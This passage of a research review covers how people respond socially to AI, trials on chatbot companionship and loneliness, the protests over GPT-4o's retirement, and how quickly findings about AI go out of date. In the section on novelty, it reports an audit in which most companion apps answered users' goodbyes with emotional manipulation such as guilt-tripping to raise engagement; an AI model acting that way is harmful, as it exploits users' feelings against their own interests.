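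Borges and Gill give an example of someone responding to software in a way that conflicted with what they believed about it. Borges built a personal agent called Liv on Anthropic's Claude, gave it a name, a picture and a phone number, and added it to group chats with friends. Borges knew exactly how Liv worked, yet wrote, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." A friend in one group asked Liv why it had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Borges and Gill interpret this as genuine hurt, though it could have been a joke. Their evidence is two months of one builder's experience and 12 interviews, so it can suggest which features matter, such as a phone number or a place in a group chat, but not how much each contributes.

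Repeating the politeness experiment with a language model could help show whether people are polite to it out of habit or because they believe it has feelings. After completing a task with an assistant, participants would rate its performance to that same assistant, to another company's assistant or on a paper form. The researchers would have to assure participants that the assistant would not store their answers, because someone who expects to use it again may have a practical reason to be kind. They could also ask half of the participants to keep a long number in mind while answering. Reeves and Nass argued that treating a machine as a mere tool takes effort, and that people tend not to manage it when tired or distracted. If so, the distracted participants should be more polite. If politeness comes from a considered belief that the assistant has feelings, distraction should not increase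 it.

### Human-like design

If social cues trigger social responses, making an AI more human-like should strengthen those responses. Many designers also expect it to make people like the AI more. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, gives the usual reason, that human-like systems seem warmer and more competent. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI need not cancel the effect. Disclosure leaves the cues in place, although it may change how people interpret them (*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, 2026).

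The meta-analysis by Li and colleagues instead found that people accepted human-like systems less. Only 18 effects involved such systems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. After adjustment for other features of the studies, its 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.66 to −0.09 standard deviations. Without adjustment, the estimate was −0.15, and the interval ran from about −0.42 to 0.12, which includes zero. The estimate also compares different studies, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer made a particular assistant more human-like. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), a meta-analysis of text chatbots, likewise says it is unclear whether and when such cues generally work.

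Theory is also mixed on whether human-like design will help. Li and colleagues note that an imperfect imitation of a person can draw attention to what is missing and make people uneasy, a reaction known as the "uncanny valley". Human-like design could also put people off because they respond to it socially, and people don't always want someone else present.

Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, found signs that people still apply social rules to computers when 48 people wrote short texts with help from a language model. In the most machine-like version of the editor, suggestions appeared all at once when the writer asked for them. In another, they appeared unprompted as the person wrote. The most human-like version added a cursor that moved around the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter. People found that the cursor helped them understand what the model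 was about to do, but they also waited for it and felt watched. Some felt that the human-like versions were judging them. This discomfort was a social response, so researchers who measured only acceptance might wrongly conclude that the human-like design had produced none.

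## Do findings on chatbot companionship hold for language models?

People can respond socially to a computer within minutes, as they did in the politeness experiments, but companionship takes longer, so researchers have to follow people for weeks or months. Before language models, these longer studies had conflicting results on whether people grow closer to a chatbot or lose interest in it, partly because their participants were different kinds of people. In newer experiments, a conversation with a language model often relieves loneliness for a while, but trials lasting several weeks have not shown that these conversations leave people less lonely. Many people who choose to keep talking to a language model stay engaged, and some ChatGPT users became attached to one particular model.

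### Recruits and volunteers

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Weizenbaum was surprised to find that people often spent hours telling ELIZA their personal secrets. The anecdote shows that people will confide in a very simple program, but not that confiding helped them or that they would have kept doing it.

In 2021, Croes and Antheunis had participants talk repeatedly to Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot, and found that the participants felt less close to it over time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants also came to find Mitsuku less enjoyable and more predictable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) points out that Croes and Antheunis's study had no control group.

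Skjuve and colleagues studied people who already used Replika, a companion app, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises both of their studies. In 2021 they interviewed 18 users, who found the relationship rewarding and valued the chatbot as accepting and non-judgmental. In 2022 they followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that bonds generally formed gradually, as users told the chatbot more about themselves, although users differed a great deal. Fabes and colleagues cite later work in which some Replika users treated the relationship as a game and others used it to reflect on themselves.

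Both results could be right. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and each rate their closeness to it at 3 out of 10. A month later, 80 of them have lost interest and would rate their closeness at 1, while the other 20 would rate it at 6. Researchers who assigned all 100 people to the chatbot would report that average closeness fell from 3 to 2, while researchers who recruited only people still using it would report that it rose from 3 to 6.

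The chatbots differed too. Mitsuku was fully scripted, whereas Replika generated some of its text with a language model. Skjuve's study therefore already involved a language model in part, and better technology may explain some of the contrast with Mitsuku. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have needed to randomly assign similar people to one chatbot or the other.

### Relief after a conversation

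De Freitas and colleagues tested whether talking to a language model immediately reduces loneliness. In April 2023, they assigned online recruits to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot, "Jessie", ran on a version of GPT-3. Some people talked to Jessie knowing it was an AI, while others believed it was a person. A positive d in the table means people became less lonely.

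| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did. Its advantage over YouTube is less certain. Loneliness fell significantly with the chatbot and not with YouTube, but this doesn't show a significant difference between the two, and both groups were small. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, although they report similar results with those people included.

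In a later, week-long experiment, 314 people talked to Jessie, a GPT-4 chatbot, for 15 minutes a day and reported their loneliness before and after. Another 362 people only reported their loneliness each day. The conversations lowered average loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20), but the relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. Before each conversation, the chatbot group was no less lonely than the control group. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, with the control group's average falling from 37.1 on day two to 33.1 on day five. The gap between people who had just talked to Jessie and the control group did not widen significantly.

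The effect on loneliness depended on how the chatbot behaved. In a third experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness (d = 0.30) more than a formal assistant that avoided emotion (d = 0.07). A chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect. People also felt much more "heard" by the companion than by the formal assistant (71 against 25 out of 100). Since all three chatbots used the same model, a result about one companion may not apply to another product built on that model.

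### Loneliness after several weeks

In a longer, controlled trial, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, only a difference above roughly 0.3 standard deviations would have been significant, so the trial cannot rule out a small benefit or harm.

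UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes the trial that found the largest difference between chatbots and people. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their co-authors assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they didn't know, some texted Sam, a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Texting Sam improved students' mood in the moment more than journaling did, but after two weeks Sam's users were as lonely as the journal writers.

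*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

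Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and those whose month was going badly may have talked more. Most participants did little more than the researchers asked, and the average was 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

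The random assignments give firmer evidence, and their effects were small. After adjustment for time spent, people using either voice were less lonely than people using text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. The standard deviation at the start was 0.77, so the difference is a Cohen's d of about 0.05. This comparison isn't fully randomised, because the voices led people to talk for longer and the researchers adjusted for that.

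In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hale and Summerfield (2025) report trials with 3,534 people in which they varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They adjusted the model's internal activity while it wrote, which let them strengthen or weaken this tendency by degrees. Participants found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

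These trials don't contradict the findings of De Freitas and colleagues. Someone who says they feel less lonely just after a friendly conversation may still say, on a questionnaire about their life in general, that they are no longer close to anyone. The short experiments measured how lonely people felt just after a conversation, while Guingrich and Graziano's 20 questions came closer to measuring how lonely they were in general.

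### A year of use

Randomised trials have so far lasted weeks, so evidence about longer periods comes from surveys of people who chose to use chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and resurveyed 439 of them after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people with higher use at the second survey had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, and this statistically accounted for much of the link between higher use and lower well-being.

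Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But the links were weak. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intensive predicted well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use, and it had no significant direct link to well-being. The researchers also used a single survey to measure both later chatbot use and time spent with other people, so they can't tell which changed first. For example, someone who moves to a new city may lose their friends and then turn to a chatbot.

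Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, were better placed to study whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, because they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness therefore comes from a single question, in an analysis that the researchers call exploratory.

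### Does closeness fade with novelty?

If closeness depends on novelty, conversations should help less as people get used to the chatbot. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell most after the first conversation, then by smaller, similar amounts after each of the next six. But a week may be too short for boredom to set in, and participants were offered a $15 bonus for finishing.

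Daily use barely changed over the four weeks of Fang and colleagues' trial, but the rules required people to keep talking. Use after a trial ends, when nobody is paying the participants, is more informative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. In the student trial, a third of those who texted another student exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while very few of Sam's users kept talking to it, according to Petrova. Most people assigned to a companion seem to stop using it over time, much as the Mitsuku study would predict, even though the newer chatbots are far better at conversation.

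Results for volunteers look different, as they did in the older research. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 331 were still using chatbots. Among these, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This is a poor estimate of what happens to users in general, because 108 people had stopped and 743 never answered the second survey. But it shows that some people's bond with a chatbot can last longer than any novelty effect plausibly would.

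Continued use doesn't prove continued closeness either. Hale and Summerfield found that liking an AI and wanting to use it diverged over four weeks, with signs that the wanting persisted. Companies can also encourage use in ways that have little to do with affection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as trying to make them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement. To test the novelty claim, researchers should therefore ask people how close they feel, as Croes and Antheunis did, and not just count their messages.

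### Is confiding in a chatbot as good as confiding in a person?

ELIZA's users showed that people will confide in a machine, but finding out whether this helps as much as confiding in a person requires a comparison with people, which much of the older research lacked. For example, De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people who had just been socially excluded were in a better mood after talking to an empathetic chatbot than after talking to one that expressed no empathy. The experiment shows that empathy makes a chatbot more helpful, but not whether talking to the chatbot helps as much as talking to a friend.

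The two newer comparisons with people had different results. Fifteen minutes with Jessie relieved loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger. Over two weeks, texting with another student reduced loneliness, but texting with Sam did not. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain this result.

UBC Psychology reports one possible explanation, that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students responded with empathy more often to a person than to Sam. But the human pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and another first-year student can become a real friend or invite them to a party. The trial would have been a fairer test of conversation itself if the human partners had been anonymous and lived too far away to meet.

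Neither comparison isolated the effect of disclosure, because people could talk about whatever they liked. Fang and colleagues came closer by assigning topics, but their study had no human partners. People given personal prompts, such as one asking what they were most grateful for, ended up only 0.03 points lonelier on the four-point scale than people who chose their own topics, and slightly less dependent on ChatGPT. The personal prompts should have reduced loneliness if disclosure to a chatbot reliably does so, though answering an assigned question differs from choosing to tell someone a secret.

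Among Character.AI users, those who kept disclosing more about themselves had lower well-being a year later. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* points out that disclosure tends to have the opposite effect in human relationships. Disclosing to a chatbot may lower well-being, or people with more troubles may have more to disclose. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Epley, who argues that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense "of being known by another person". That would fit the student trial, in which Sam's users felt better for a while but no less lonely.

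The older claim therefore holds best for how people feel immediately after talking to a chatbot. Over two weeks, a person helped more than a chatbot in the best available comparison, at least for students surrounded by potential friends. The students were not very lonely to begin with, and Dunn suggests that a chatbot companion might do more for isolated older people.

### Do only lonely people become attached?

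Early studies of Replika suggested that attachment was a response to isolation. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xie and Pentina, who found that distressed and isolated people could become attached when the chatbot offered emotional support. Another survey found that students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student. Both studies looked at people who had sought out a companion, so they can show that loneliness is common among such users but can't rule out attachment in people who aren't lonely.

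Guingrich and Graziano could test this more directly because they assigned people to Replika whether or not they wanted a companion. Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with how much people later attributed human qualities, such as consciousness, to the chatbot (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Wanting company at that moment had a moderate correlation (0.40). Wanting company differs from loneliness because a person with many friends may want company on a particular evening, while a chronically lonely person may have given up on it. Seeing human qualities in a chatbot also differs from being attached to it, though people who do one may be more likely to do the other.

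The trials by Hale and Summerfield provide stronger evidence that attachment does not depend only on who the user is. The trials randomly assigned people to different versions of the model, so differences in attachment between the groups must have come from how the model behaved. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, most participants had never used a companion app, and their emotional dependence after the first week averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. A short daily conversation with an ordinary assistant does not seem to make most people dependent on it.

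Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. But loneliness is a poor guide to who uses them most. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, social network size and signs of problematic use were better predictors.

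### The protests over GPT-4o

People grieved for chatbots before the protests over GPT-4o. In a 2024 study by Banks, some users of the companion app Soulmate AI described its shutdown as a technical deletion and others as a death. OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-4o as a general assistant. It had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored access after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

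The replacement of GPT-4o was a rough natural experiment, because ChatGPT kept its name and its place on people's phones while mainly the model behind it changed. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had thought of the old model as a friend and wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." If people had been attached only to the product, they would have had little reason to mourn.

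*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts about the first removal and found signs of relational attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and they objected to losing it without warning. Only 93 posts expressed both attachment to the model and dependence on it for practical tasks.

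Wu's much larger study, published in August 2026, covers 61,846 original posts on X that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories that Wu had defined, and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to changes to it, in 22,879 posts. Each post could have up to two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

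| Reason | Posts | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 8,403 | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 7,002 | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 2,597 | 11.4% |

The most common reason was the relationship, but most posts that gave a reason did not mention it. The category also includes more than attachment, such as trust, emotional support and a sense of safety. Among posts that cited personalised support or a shared history with the model, 63% also cited trust or the relationship. This fits Skjuve's finding that bonds develop gradually through use, although here the use often began with work or study.

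These figures count posts, and the average account posted almost ten times, so a small number of very committed users could have produced many of the 8,403 posts about trust and the relationship. The study also leaves out people who were content with GPT-5 and people who missed GPT-4o but did not join the campaign. It therefore can't show what share of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o, or whether those users were lonely. Campaigners may also choose reasons they expect to persuade OpenAI, even if other reasons matter more to them.

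The sorting is uncertain too. Wu has so far checked only how the reasons were sorted, using 200 posts, five language models and one person. For the category of trust and relationship, the person's agreement with the majority of the models was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to support the broad finding that many posts were about a relationship, but not small differences between categories.

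The posts also don't show which quality of GPT-4o people missed. Many users called its successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, concluded that the models differed in something other than empathy. Users also knew that OpenAI had replaced the model, and knowing this could by itself make a conversation feel different. Researchers could test this by giving attached users unlabelled conversations with GPT-4o and a successor, then asking which felt like the model they knew. If users could not tell the models apart, their bond would depend partly on believing that they were talking to the same model.

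## How quickly do findings about people and AI go out of date?

Nobody has measured how quickly findings about people and AI go out of date, and there is probably no single rate. Claims about how accurate a model is, or what it cannot do, can become outdated within a year. Some claims about how people behave have held since the 1990s. Other findings that seem to be about people, such as whether a physician with an AI outperforms the AI alone, also depend heavily on how good the AI is.

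A result can go out of date because the developer withdraws the model and nobody can repeat the experiment. It can also go out of date while the model is still available, if almost everyone has moved on to another one. The same can happen if users change, for example if they have now used assistants for years and the original participants had not.

### Temporal validity

Temporal validity is how far a finding from one time holds at another. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) treats it as a special case of the problem of whether a result from one setting applies in another. Researchers can often solve that problem by reweighting the result to match the new population. Suppose a 2023 experiment finds that wrong advice misleads 60% of people who have never used a chatbot and 40% of weekly users. In a country where 80% of people are weekly users and the rest have never used one, wrong advice should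 mislead about 44% (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40).

Reweighting works only if the experiment included every kind of person and circumstance found in the new setting. Suppose that by 2040 most young adults have had an AI assistant since childhood. The 2023 experiment included nobody like that, so there is no figure to reweight. Researchers who lack data on another country can collect it there, but they cannot yet collect data on the young adults of 2040.

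Munger's own example is censorship before the Arab Spring, the uprisings across the Middle East in the early 2010s. Censorship had reliably given governments favourable media coverage, but this stopped once enough people had camera phones and internet access. Earlier researchers could not have estimated how smartphones would affect censorship, because nobody had smartphones yet.

The problem is worst where the subject changes quickly, and Munger considers it a major source of error in research on online behaviour. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* discusses experiments on Facebook and Instagram that researchers ran in 2020 and published in 2023. One replaced some users' recommended posts with a chronological feed. Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, so the product had already changed when the results were published.

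*Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a 2023 article by Munger, summarises the article as arguing that researchers who are unwilling to make strong assumptions generally cannot produce findings that apply to the future. The reply suggests that this may be too pessimistic. The history of automation bias gives the reply some support, because people accepted wrong messages from cockpit software in the 1990s, from clinical software later and from language models in 2025. But it is clear only in hindsight that this bias would persist. The politeness effect also looked secure in 1996, but Heyselaar did not find it in 2022.

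### How old are the models that researchers test?

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, counting the days from the release of the newest model tested to the appearance of each study. The median was 281 days (about nine months), and the range was 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post before peer review. But even in preprints, the models can be old. In three that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were about 15 to 24 months old.

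In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor. Only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model.

Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so the sample is not representative of AI research. Iacono also did not estimate how fast results go out of date, and describes the "half-lives" in the title as a metaphor. The ages may understate how old the models that each study mainly examined were, because a study counts as recent if it added one new model to a comparison of old ones.

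Larger audits also found a lag between a model's release and the publication of research on it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 medical publications and could estimate the age of the newest model in about half of them. The average age of that model at publication rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the spring of 2026. The average would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of model families instead of moving to newer models.

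The median randomised trial in this collection tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the models researchers choose, not to the time trials take. Of the trials, 62% named a model family that was no longer receiving updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies that named a family still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies.

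The evidence for that explanation is weak. Only 22 trials named a model family still receiving updates. The main measure also seems to be based on the assumption that these trials used a recent release, so a trial that ran a two-year-old version of GPT-4 could look almost up to date. And a model that was current when a trial began may have been abandoned by the time the results appeared, so the trial would count as having chosen an old model because of the delay.

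*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far tested models lagged in ability rather than age. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the best model tested and the best one available at the time of testing was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

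The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't include the test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor found a date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse, and assumed that testing in the rest happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. They caution that a gap between the tested model and the best available one does not show that a newer model would produce a different result.

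Many of the studies in these audits tested models on their own. Experiments on people usually take longer, so the 21 months for randomised trials is probably a better guide to them than the three months for preprints. Some of the best evidence comes from models that were even older at publication. Everett and colleagues published their trial of physicians and GPT-4 in 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023.

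### Models that researchers can no longer run

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) looked at how long models remain available after a study appears. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years.

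Most of those models were still available when the paper came out, and developers had already retired the model in only 2.9% of all mentions. Among models with a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, so other researchers usually had about a year and a half to repeat the work. For some models they had far less. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement.

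The 41.6% could easily rise. It counts GPT-4o, the second most common model, as permanently available because OpenAI had not announced when developers would lose access. It also excludes papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose studies are even harder to repeat. On the other hand, about 12% of mentions were of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

Researchers can also keep access to a model after ordinary users lose it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though Wolfrath and colleagues still list it as active for developers. Researchers with that access could repeat a GPT-4o experiment exactly, but the results would describe how people respond to a model that ChatGPT no longer offers.

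A model's retirement matters less when participants see only prepared text. Kim and colleagues wrote the answers of their fictional assistant Theta in advance, so anyone could show the same answers to new participants. De Freitas and colleagues let people talk freely with the chatbot Jessie, and nobody can repeat those conversations without the models that produced them.

### Changes under the same name

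A model can also change while its name stays the same. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that developers may update a commercial model without saying so, alter its behaviour through undisclosed training or redirect requests to a different model. Iacono cites a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered a safeguard could go to another model, Opus 4.8. Two people in the same experiment could therefore use "Fable 5" and receive answers from different models.

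Unannounced changes to an assistant are a particular problem for studies that follow people over time. Suppose a developer makes an assistant warmer in the third week of a four-week trial. If participants then report feeling closer to it, the researchers may attribute this to growing familiarity rather than to the change in the assistant.

Researchers could at least look for such changes if studies identified the exact model version, but many do not. In Iacono's audit, only seven of the 40 studies did. Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined medical publications and found that half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the system they tested, while 83% of studies comparing models did.

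A developer's decisions can also disrupt a study that is still running. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), 120 students who had taken one programming course described simple programs in plain English, and OpenAI's Codex model tried to write the code. Partway through, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week. After public protest, it postponed the withdrawal until early 2024, and the researchers were able to finish. Otherwise, they would have had to stop early or give the remaining students a different model, which would have made those students' results hard to compare with the earlier ones.

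### When the users change

Participants' performance can also shift within a single experiment, even when the model stays the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT between that study's pilot and its main experiment, which ran from March to July 2023. Students who took part in the last month did significantly better than earlier ones, although Codex was the same throughout. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that later students may have become more familiar with language models, or may have taken their programming course more recently. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

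Most of the students had finished their programming course before such tools became common, and Nguyen and colleagues expect students like them to become increasingly hard to find. This kind of ageing is difficult to reverse, because researchers can't preserve a population that has never used a model, even if they archive the model itself.

The loss of participants who have no expectations of an assistant makes it harder to study how people first form those expectations. It matters less for experiments on how regular users respond to a wrong answer, which can recruit regular users today.

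### Which claims age fastest?

Iacono ranks claims by how quickly a new model or product change is likely to make them out of date. Nobody has yet validated this proposed ranking.

| Kind of claim | Examples | Expected ageing |
|---|---|---|
| What current models can do | Accuracy, rankings, "AI cannot do this" | Fast |
| How a product behaves | Refusals, speed, cost, use of tools | Fast |
| How and why errors occur | Types of mistake, effects of wording | Varies |
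| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption, workflow | Often slow |

How quickly a claim goes out of date also depends on its wording. "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" will remain true, but "language models score 68%" may soon be false. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in their audit drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Claims about what AI cannot do are the most fragile, because a single new model can refute them.

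There is good evidence that claims about what language models can do age quickly. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 74.9% on a test of fixing real software problems. The test conditions differed, so not all of the gain came from the model. The car experiment has probably aged too, because many assistants can now look up the figure that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

The evidence that claims about people go out of date slowly is more mixed. The direction of an effect has often stayed the same. Explanations made wrong answers more convincing in 2020, when narrow AI models gave the advice, and again in 2025 with text from language models. But the size of an effect, or the general level of an attitude, can change quickly. When Fu and Hanaki repeated their own experiment, for example, students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight than before. Acceptance of AI decisions in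 Switzerland fell slightly within 18 months, while aversion to AI in experiments has slowly declined.

Findings about people and AI working together are the clearest exception to the ranking. They can change as fast as the AI does, even if people's behavior doesn't change, although they seem to belong in the last row of the table. One example is a person who is right 70% of the time alone and handles disagreements as the dermatology physicians did, with a relative AI reliance of 0.64 and a relative self-reliance of 0.65. The table again assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

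| AI alone | Person with AI | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% | 6 points better |
| 85% | 83% | 2 points worse |
| 95% | 87% | 8 points worse |

A researcher who tested this person with the weakest AI would report that people and AI do better together, but would report that people make the AI's results worse if the test used the strongest AI. Vaccaro's meta-analysis only covers studies up to mid-2023, so its average may no longer hold for current systems, even if people's ability to judge advice hasn't changed.

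Remedies such as withholding an AI's conclusion also become harder to justify as the AI's advice improves. The finding that withholding the conclusion makes people reject more advice may therefore remain valid much longer than a recommendation to withhold it.

### Experienced programmers, 2025 and 2026

A trial of AI tools for programmers shows how hard it can be to tell why a result has changed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They listed their tasks before the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

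In a study by Becker and colleagues, programmers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for other programmers or for better AI.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

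| Programmers | Average change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the returning programmers, the estimate moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup in less than a year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 19% slowdown is for all 16 original programmers and the 18% speedup is for only the ten who returned. The six who did not return may have been unusual. The new programmers are even harder to compare with the original group, because they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

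Better tools are an obvious explanation. In the first trial, programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and Becker and colleagues listed its low reliability among five likely causes of the slowdown. During 2025, more programmers began using AI agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. (This Codex is a newer product than the model in the student experiment, although OpenAI gave both the same name.)

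The programmers had also changed. Only 44% of the original group had used Cursor before the first trial, and by the second they had had months to practise with AI. Practice alone may not explain much, because Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. But people had also begun to work differently. Some chose different tasks to suit the agents, and some worked on something else while an agent ran. This made it hard to tell how long a task had taken, so part of the change in results could be measurement error.

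METR considers selection the most serious problem. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

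An experiment can miss a large benefit from AI if participants hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would shorten six of them by 10% and the other four by 60%, for an average saving of 30%. If the programmer submits only the first six, the experiment will find a saving of 10%. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI. If these were the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was.

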